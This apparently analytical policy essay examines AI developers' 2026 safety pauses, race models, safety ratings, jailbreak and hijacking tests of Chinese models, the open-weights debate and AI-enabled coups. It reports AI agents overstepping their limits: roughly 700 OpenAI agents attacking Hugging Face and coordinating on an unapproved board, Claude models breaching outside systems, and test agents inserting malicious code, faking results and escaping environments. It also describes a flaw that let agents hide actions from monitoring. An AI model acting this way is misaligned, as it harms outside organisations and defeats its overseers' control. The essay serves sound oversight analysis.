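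Outsiders couldn't fully confirm that OpenAI's systems were secure. On 22 October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood hadn't checked the repairs.

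Training resumed, but OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, cited the decision as an example of holding back a model to meet the company's safety standards.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using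 a newly trained model to research future ones.

He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over American rivals, and between 12% and 23% of a lead of six to twelve months. Anthropic would lose at most six weeks, since its researchers can use the time for other work and its rivals may slow down too. Even so, the loss is probably more than a typical safety paper would take from a leader's lead by helping its followers.

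The delay also looks smaller beside Anthropic's overall speed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all of this progress stopped for six weeks and continued at the doubled pace for the next 20, Anthropic would still achieve as much in those 26 weeks as it would have in 40 weeks at the old pace.

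| Date | Gap between developers | Change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Open-weight models six to ten months behind at hacking for most of the year (AISI) | OpenAI may adjust its requirements after a rival's unsafe release | The risks outside OpenAI may change |
| February 2026 | Best open-weight models four months behind on average from January to May (Epoch AI) | Anthropic promises a delay only if it has a significant lead | Ambiguous tests, slow governments, safeguards too hard for one company |
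| August 2026 | Open-weight models four to seven months behind at hacking in July (AISI) | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose pauses in some training | Incidents, and Astra's hacking ability |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models six to seven months behind at hacking by October (Epoch AI) | OpenAI pauses training for 11 days and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A model's internet access; GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour in tests |
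| November 2026 | American companies a few months apart, and at most six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (Amodei) | Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |

The figures for the gap come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. The gap that matters in the 2013 model is between the top two developers, and it was small throughout. Taken literally, the model predicts almost no precautions at any of these dates, but developers clearly took more than that. The later version, in which luck helps decide the winner, fits better because it allows close rivals to keep some safeguards.

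### Why the promises weakened while restraint grew

Competition is the most natural explanation for the changes to the written rules, since both companies made their obligations depend on rivals. The timing adds little support, because neither change came just after a sudden loss of lead. Anthropic may also have learned how hard its early promises would be to keep, and might have softened them even with a comfortable lead.

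Regulation could have contributed too. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and a company has less reason to promise a lot if a regulator can hold it to its promises. But Anthropic uses a separate compliance document for these laws, so this explanation is less convincing for version 3.0.

Incidents explain the September pause best, because it began on the day of the incident and ended after OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it found. They explain the Astra pause less well, because OpenAI had learned something about the model's abilities before the model did any harm. Better knowledge of the risks is the more direct cause of that pause. The two explanations overlap, since the Hugging Face break-in also taught OpenAI what its models could do. The Free Press Journal reports that the company said its tighter safeguards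 were not solely a response to the break-in.

Public pressure is the hardest explanation to rule out for Anthropic's November announcement. The company had gone public on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, and faced growing criticism over the speed of AI development. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't react badly to the delay, though other news may have moved the price. Amodei also had a political aim. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include limits on the pace of AI, and presented Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following it voluntarily.

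The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards that wouldn't penalise caution. In it, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Both companies seem to believe that competition discourages safety, although both had just accepted some competitive disadvantage by pausing. They would also benefit from rules that slow their rivals, so their statements are weaker evidence than their pauses. Agreement may be difficult in any case, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, which describes Altman presenting three pacing proposals to employees in October.

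thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Anthropic's example helps as much as Amodei thinks. Amodei argues that a leading company can draw others towards better practices, and he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. The critic replies that Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate, and that a company can set an example from second place. If so, safety gives less reason to protect Anthropic's lead than Amodei suggests.

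Several observations could separate these explanations:

- If competition is decisive, Anthropic should be more likely to start pretraining in January after a strong release by a rival, even if its security work is unfinished. Publishing the criteria for restarting would let outsiders check.
- If incidents are decisive, companies that have had none should pause less, whatever their position in the race. Meta's delay would be a useful case if the company explained what prompted it.
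- If better knowledge is decisive, restraint should follow test results, and expensive measures such as OpenAI's monitoring should continue after the incidents have faded from the news.
- If public pressure is decisive, companies should prefer measures that are visible but cheap. Embedded evaluators could see how much work had really stopped.

The American restrictions on overseas computing may put Chinese developers further behind, which would provide another test of the 2013 model. It would gain support if American companies then spent more time on safety, but its assumption that leaders use their lead for safety would look weaker if they released products at the same pace. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing policy proposals on the speed of development, which may reveal more about how it would use extra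 time.

### How the rules change the weights

Under Anthropic's rule, research that speeds up a follower can directly weaken the leader's safeguards. Suppose Anthropic has a four-month lead that it considers significant, and needs six months to make its next model safe. Under the rule, it can wait four months and would then be free to proceed with two months of safety work unfinished. If a paper saves the nearest follower a month, Anthropic can wait only three months, which would leave three months of work unfinished. The lead shrinks by the same amount however cautious the follower is.

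The same paper would have no effect if the safeguards needed only two months, because a three-month lead would still be long enough. It would also have no effect through this rule if Anthropic had no significant lead to begin with, as may have been the case for much of 2026. Helping an open-weight developer that stays behind Anthropic's closest rival would leave the relevant lead unchanged, as in the 2013 model.

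OpenAI's clause instead gives weight to uplift that helps a developer release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, however large OpenAI's lead is. An open-weight developer is the most likely to trigger the clause, because users can often remove a downloaded model's protections. Uplift to a developer with strong safeguards wouldn't trigger it, and neither would further uplift to a careless developer whose unsafe system had already led OpenAI to adjust its requirements. The weight is therefore highest for a careless developer just below the high-risk level, regardless of its nationality.

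Restraint after an incident doesn't depend on a developer's lead in the same way. OpenAI would have had the same reason to stop on 20 September whether its nearest competitor was one month behind or ten, so a paper that helped the competitor wouldn't have removed that reason. The paper could still have affected how long OpenAI stopped, because a developer risks more with each extra week of repairs when a rival is close.

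## Whether leading developers are more careful: ratings, tests and the incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic lost time to the pauses of 2026, so both companies are willing to give up at least some speed for safety. The first premise of the case for weighting a follower's uplift as more harmful is that leading developers are more careful than those behind them, and the pauses don't show that. Testing the premise requires measurements that cover both leaders and followers, and only a few exist.

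### Three meanings of caution

People may call a developer careful because of its *stated policy*, its *conduct* or its low *harm rate*. Stated policy is what the developer has promised to do. Conduct is which tests it runs, how well it contains its own systems, and what it holds back from release. Harm rate is how much harm its systems do relative to their capability and how much they are used. Conduct best reflects the speed and performance that a developer gives up for safety, but most of it happens inside the company, so outsiders mainly see promises and accidents.

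A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another. xAI has published a safety framework and Z.ai hasn't, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI an F for current harms and Z.ai a C-. They criticised xAI over reports that its Grok models had produced sexual images of minors on a large scale. They also found no procedure at xAI linking its framework's thresholds to release decisions, so the framework may not have constrained anything.

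The harm a developer can cause also depends on how strong its models are, how many users they have and how many copies it runs, so a developer with good policies can cause more harm than one with no written policy.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, it used public documents and a company survey to gather evidence on nine companies, with a cutoff of 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains containing 37 indicators in total. The experts included Robert Trager, who co-wrote several of the race models, and Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing. They each decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The overall score is the average of the domain scores, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

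The table leaves out the sixth domain, governance.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- | F | D |
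| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have an average overall score of 2.3, far above the other six companies. Among those six, nationality makes almost no difference. The three Chinese companies average 0.74, while Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral average 0.77.

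The index rewards disclosure heavily. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing. One of those ten is whether the company answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't. Another is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe. A company that tested its models thoroughly and published nothing would get poor grades, and the institute concedes that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor safety work. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

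Mistral objected that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is fair for at least one indicator, which covers whether a developer stops users from disabling safeguards by training the model further, because developers who release weights can do little to prevent that. But releasing weights doesn't keep a developer from publishing a safety framework or answering the survey.

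The gap also varies by domain. It is widest in risk assessment, where the reviewers mostly judged how well companies document their tests. In current harms, which depends more on how models behave, Z.ai and Alibaba are one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta and xAI. This domain also covers privacy, watermarks and military work, and the reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", so even these ratings don't reflect outcomes alone.

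Existential safety is the domain closest to the disasters in the race models, and no developer scored above D+ in it. The reviewers found that even the top three had no explicit safety strategy. They did better than the rest because they had done more research and supported more outside researchers. Those differences seem a fairly weak basis for assuming that a disaster would be much less likely if one of them won the race.

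The evidence about conduct also reflects poorly on the leading developers. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished testing its model only after the company had used it widely in-house. This timing matters because the incidents of July 2026 happened before or outside any public release.

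### Chinese safety frameworks

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have no published safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. Mistral has none either. Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and Mistral had both promised to publish one at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, so at least two developers in this group broke a commitment, while Anthropic and OpenAI have only weakened similar ones.

At least one Chinese developer has such a document. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds its own models, published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing. The framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and any company could adopt it.

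A company that hasn't published a safety document may still have safeguards. Chinese companies must follow national rules, and the institute gives its reviewers a summary of these rules so that they don't judge Chinese companies by American habits of voluntary publication. The reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for having dedicated safety teams, but thought the two companies' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation. They described complete reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity".

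For weighting uplift, it hardly matters whether a precaution comes from the company or the state, as long as the company takes it. The lack of a published framework matters more, because without one outsiders can't tell what the company would do if a model turned out to be dangerous. They could reasonably treat Z.ai's caution as unknown, and the index's D- for safety frameworks probably implies more knowledge of that caution than anyone has.

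### Government tests of Chinese models

Testers can avoid the disclosure problem by downloading an open-weight model and testing it. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's training to refuse, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. These results are the strongest evidence that a particular follower released models with weak safeguards.

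Z.ai's model did much better the following summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. When CAISI searched automatically for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

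GLM-5.2 refused less reliably when a request didn't sound malicious. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

Part of this gap comes from release policy. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters in place. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use in its service, and it warns that tests of that service might give different results. CAISI's comparison is the right one for judging the risk of misuse, because a criminal can also download the model and run it without filters, but it is weaker evidence of how careful Z.ai's engineers are.

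There is little evidence on how careful Moonshot is. The AI Safety Index doesn't cover the company, and CAISI examined its Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 only for capability and censorship. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, but this doesn't show whether Moonshot gives up speed for safety.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has had one relevant test. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to build software exploits or attack a simulated network. To measure capability, they tested the American models with outside filters switched off, so the results can't be used to compare safeguards.

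Weak safeguards do not always mean a high risk of harm. In 41 tasks, K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models did so in an average of 20. A model that refuses nothing may therefore do less damage than a much stronger one whose safeguards occasionally fail, at least until its developer catches up. Uplift to Moonshot would make K3's successors more capable without improving their safeguards, unless the research also helps with those.

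CAISI has a stake in the results. It belongs to the Commerce Department, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, responded to the DeepSeek evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates". But CAISI also published GLM-5.2's good results against hijacking, which it would probably have played down if it only wanted to embarrass Chinese companies.

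### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July. In its investigation, OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, and it announced the next day that its models were responsible.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Early accounts had mentioned one or two agents, but the investigators found that roughly 700 had taken part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more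 than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved.

OpenAI could redact the report, though Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from cases they marked, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI had demanded extremely restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted reviewers to have the kind of access that American air accident investigators get. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, but Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still hadn't disclosed everything.

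OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected ones, or about one in 23,500.

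Anthropic disclosed these incidents nine days after OpenAI's announcement. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes them to misconfigured test environments and dates them to between April and July, so the earliest went unreported for about three months or more. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed either.

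AISI, a careful government tester, had the same kind of trouble. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in late July. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, including trying to insert malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

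Other incidents have had much less attention. METR has documented 44 in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At least one follower, Alibaba, has had a similar problem. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index mention an incident there that involved "agentic behaviors without permission" and credit the company with handling it properly.

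### Careless leaders or more exposed ones

There is a good case that the incidents show carelessness. OpenAI ran a very large number of agents with hacking skills at once and didn't stop them from organising. Anthropic misconfigured its tests and missed the consequences for months. Closer monitoring of the agents during the tests, an ordinary precaution, could have caught much of this behaviour sooner. AISI similarly concluded that it had judged open internet access acceptable with weaker models and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

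The opposing case is that leading developers have more incidents because they run stronger models, test them more and report more of what goes wrong. A weaker model may never escape a badly built test environment, and a company that runs fewer hacking tests has fewer chances to have an accident in one. Accidents also go unreported when a company doesn't review its records, and Anthropic's incidents would probably still be unknown if it hadn't reviewed its own.

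An invented example shows how far this could distort the count. Suppose a leader's agents break out once in every 20,000 runs and a follower's once in every 10,000. The leader does ten times as many runs and finds and discloses every incident, while the follower finds and discloses half. The leader would then disclose ten times as many incidents as the follower, even though its failure rate is half as high.

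| | Leader | Follower | Follower doing as many runs as the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in a year | 200,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Incidents | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Incidents the public hears about | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Newspapers would report ten incidents at the leader and one at the follower, although the follower is twice as likely to have an accident in any given run. Even if the follower grew to the leader's size, newspapers would report the same number of incidents at both while the follower had twice as many accidents.

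The incident count is the right measure of which company is doing more harm this year, and the leader has five times as many incidents as the follower. The last column is more relevant to weighting uplift, because it estimates what the follower would do with stronger systems. However, it assumes that the follower's failure rate stays the same as it grows. A follower might get better at containment with practice, or its stronger models might escape more often.

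Leading developers are still partly at fault, because being careful includes matching containment to what a model can do. A company that builds stronger agents but keeps its old safeguards has become less careful, even if nobody else would have done better. Money and attention may not be enough to fix this, since researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

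We can separate the two explanations by giving different developers' models the same task under the same conditions, as AISI accidentally did in its exercise.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The company with the best grade in the AI Safety Index made the model with by far the worst record here. The sample is less informative than it looks, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused what earlier ones had left behind. AISI had also misconfigured some runs, so the task appeared impossible to the agent unless it went beyond its limits. Still, the number of runs can't explain the difference between 21% and 3%, since it was similar for both models. Capability might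 explain part of the difference, and so might how each company trains its models.

AISI tested the models after removing the filters that protect ordinary users, so the exercise left out much of what the two companies do for safety. Removing the filters also makes the test a useful warning for anyone who relies on a company's policies, because the most capable models often run without them inside a laboratory.

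### How large a difference the evidence supports

The earlier invented examples gave the leader a 5% chance of disaster and the follower 20%. The evidence doesn't support a fourfold difference between leaders and followers in general. DeepSeek's 2025 models were much worse than American ones at resisting misuse, but GLM-5.2 had closed a good part of that gap by July 2026. No measurement shows that followers are more likely to lose control of their own systems.

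A twofold difference seems easier to defend, though it is a judgement rather than a measurement. If the follower's chance of disaster is 10% instead of 20%, uplift that raises its chance of arriving first from 10% to 12% adds 0.1 percentage points to the total risk, compared with 0.3 points in the original example. An assessor who thinks accidents are the main danger could reasonably set the difference at zero until better evidence appears.

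The difference is clearest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on one side and DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral on the other. Meta is somewhere in between. Z.ai and Alibaba do worse than the top three on paper, but their models don't behave much worse. Moonshot has mostly not been measured. I would weight the top three equally. Anthropic scores about 0.4 points higher than OpenAI in the index, but its models' conduct in July is a reason to doubt that this reflects a real difference in the risk of accidents.

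These differences may not last. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute found Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, have weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, so the leaders have lost part of their advantage in stated policy. The index's evidence ends in early June, before the July incidents and the pauses that followed, either of which could change the next grades. Five of the eight companies graded in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions changed grade. The same three stayed on top, but xAI dropped from fourth to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. A weight based on a follower's current rating could therefore be out of date by the time the follower benefits from a paper.

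## The 2026 open-weights letter and the argument from concentrated power

Helping a less careful follower can be worthwhile if one company or government would otherwise control the strongest AI and nobody could restrain it. In July 2026, much of the American technology industry used a milder version of this argument to defend open-weight models.

### The letter and its signers

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, some officials in Washington considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and other organisations argued against restrictions in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia shared it in his first post on X (Lichtenberg, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, 2026).

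The signers argued that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, keep prices down, and save customers from depending on one supplier. On safety, they argued that defenders need models about as strong as the ones attackers use, and that outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they can examine. They also argued that relying on a few closed models would create "single points of failure" and leave critical technology with a few providers. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified copies are hard to trace.

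The letter's signatories asked the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also wanted officials to treat distillation as an ordinary technique and to use narrower legal measures against unlawful copying of closed models.

Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mistral were among the first to sign the letter. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reported 77 signers by 27 July, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August, including Amazon. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

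Commercial interest explains many of the signatures. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Nvidia had also invested about $800 million in another signer, the open-weight developer Reflection AI. Google and OpenAI fit this explanation less well because they mostly sell access to closed models, but they gave up little by signing, since the letter contains no promise to release anything.

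### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic also had money at stake. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He acknowledged that a ban would shield American companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

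His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression. He thought it didn't matter whether such a government's models had open weights, since the most dangerous one might go only to the Chinese army and security ministry. His lesser fear was misuse and loss of control. He thought open-weights models were potentially riskier than closed ones in this respect, whatever country they came from, because developers can't monitor or withdraw them. Banning American businesses from using them would not help, since those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

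Amodei proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two measures would also weaken Anthropic's competitors, so his support for them doesn't establish his motive. He accepted the letter's points about access, competition and customer control, but doubted that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years.

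Both sides worried about concentrated power, the signers about dependence on a few companies and Amodei about the Chinese government. Uplift to a Chinese developer could reduce the danger the signers described while increasing the one Amodei described.

### What the government did

On 4 August, the White House told American companies that its voluntary testing programme wouldn't cover Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. This was a setback for Amodei's proposal, although the government can still download and test the models after release, as CAISI does.

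Zhou reported that by mid-October the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models or put their developers on its main trade blacklist. Congress was considering narrower limits. A House bill would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them, and a Senate defence bill would stop the Pentagon from buying models that derive substantially from Chinese ones.

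The outcome on weights so far is close to what the signers wanted, and the outcome on chips has been close to what Amodei wanted since the November limits on Chinese access to overseas computing power. It's hard to know how much the letter contributed, because Sacks had already championed open weights and the administration already opposed compulsory licensing.

### Why dispersing capability might be worth some accident risk

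The argument from concentrated power is stronger than the commercial version of it in the letter. Rulers today need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Very powerful AI could replace those people, and whoever controlled it could then ignore strikes, courts and elections. Only somebody with comparable AI could resist. If uplift goes only to the leader, nobody else may have it, and the leader could make its control permanent.

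The earlier calculation of accident risk leaves out the risk of concentrated power. A developer can be extremely good at preventing accidents and still use its AI to seize power, or give the AI to a government that does.

Some companies faced mild forms of dependence on a gatekeeper in the summer of 2026. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest closed models, though a White House official said it doesn't approve private companies' releases. During a dispute over a security flaw, export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, Axios reported. A company running downloaded weights on its own machines would have kept working. Hugging Face relied on this independence when it investigated the July attack on its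 systems, using open models after commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs. Closed developers could meet some of this need by giving trusted defenders special access, but the defenders would still depend on the developers' permission.

OpenAI's founders made a similar argument in 2015. Elon Musk, one of them, said the best protection against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group could have superior power. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, described the dispute that followed among safety researchers, some of whom feared a monopoly and others misuse. She suggested publishing papers and data but not all the code needed to run a very powerful system. Developers might, for example, publish the part that specifies the system's goals, so the public could judge them, and withhold the part that makes the system good at achieving them.

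### Bostrom's analysis of openness

The most thorough early treatment was *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had also co-written the 2013 race model. He used "openness" mainly to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He asked how openness would affect the problems of getting very powerful AI to do what its designers intend and getting the people who control it to use it for the common good.

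Openness makes the first problem harder by tightening the race. When every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them get close to the front. Bostrom considered a case in which developers need six months to design and test the final safeguards, and can start only after the rest of the system works. In a tight race, a developer that stops for six months loses the lead to a less careful one. Suppose, for illustration, that each rival independently has a 10% chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards. The chance that at least one will is 27% with three rivals and 65% with ten.

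A tight race also rules out safeguards that make a system perform worse. A developer with a large lead could run a safe system that was a hundred times slower than an unsafe one while it looked for a better method, but a developer with close rivals would lose its position if it did this. The 2013 model treats safety as a single number chosen in advance, so it leaves out safety work that can start only near the end of the race, when a lead is most useful.

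On the political problem, openness makes it less likely that a small group captures the benefits of AI, but it also makes it less likely that the world ends up with a single highest level of decision-making, which Bostrom calls a *singleton*. A singleton need not be a dictatorship, since many people could share control of it, and it could solve problems that independent powers can't. For example, if a future weapon is cheap to make and almost impossible to defend against, each additional independent group that can make it raises the chance that someone uses it.

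Bostrom tentatively concluded that a tighter race is bad for humanity's long-term survival, even after accounting for the lower risk that a small group takes control. He thought that people who care mainly about those alive today have more reason to want a close race, because getting some share of an enormously rich future matters much more to them than how large that share is.

He also doubted that many competing AI systems would keep one another under control. Open development could make this less likely, since developers who build on the same published code may copy the same flaw.

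Bostrom nevertheless favoured sharing safety techniques, provided this didn't reveal too much else. He also thought openness about goals was useful, because it can build trust and so reduce enmity, in the sense used in race models. But if a developer plans to become secretive later, its present openness isn't a credible promise to share.

### Whether computing power or ideas are scarce

Openness could strengthen or weaken the governments and large companies that are already powerful. If computing power is the main constraint, sharing ideas would make success depend on who has the hardware. Hardware is expensive and governments can partly control it, so influence over the future would roughly follow existing wealth and power.

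If ideas are the main constraint, openness could instead help a small group that finds the last missing idea. In Bostrom's simple formula, a team of n researchers working for y years finds all k ideas a developer needs with probability (1 − exp(−rny))^k, where r is the rate per year at which each researcher finds any particular idea. The table sets ry to 0.1, so rny is 0.1 for one researcher and 1 for a team of ten.

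| Ideas still missing | Chance for one researcher | Chance for a team of ten | Team's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 times |
| 2 | 0.9% | 40% | 44 times |
| 5 | 0.0008% | 10% | About 13,000 times |

When only one idea is missing, ten people working separately are as likely to find it as the team, with a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeds. The chance that any of them succeeds falls below 0.01% when five ideas are missing, because each person has to find all five alone. Publishing four of the five ideas therefore removes most of the advantage of being large. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, and it ignores computing power.

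Moonshot's expected delays without foreign chips suggest that computing power is the tighter constraint in 2026. If so, a published paper mainly helps companies and states that already have large data centres. Publication might disperse power by turning a race between three strong laboratories into one between eight, but it gives very little to a university, a small country or an ordinary citizen.

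### Which routes to power a stronger follower could block

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a few people could take over a country with AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. The first column of the table lists the dangers the paper identifies, the middle column applies the paper's reasoning to a follower's uplift, and the last column lists some of the paper's remedies.

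| Route to power | What a stronger follower changes | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|
| A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to that leader | Very little, and the leader gains another possible supplier | Train AI to obey the law; limit how many autonomous weapons one person commands |
| A developer builds AI with a hidden loyalty, and an army adopts it | A capable rival can inspect the system or supply an independent one | Audit models and training data; buy from several developers |
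| One developer gets far ahead of all the others | The gap shrinks | Give independent bodies access to the strongest systems |
| An executive or official takes sole control of the leading developer's best systems | Rivals may resist, but the person keeps control inside the company | Give boards, staff, auditors and legislators access or usage records |

Dispersing AI capability among many developers works best against a developer that is pulling away from the rest, and much less well against a head of state who can order AI from any company. For example, Axios reported that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026, during a dispute with the government over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's refusal was a check on the government, but the more capable suppliers there are, the easier it is for a government to find one that will agree.

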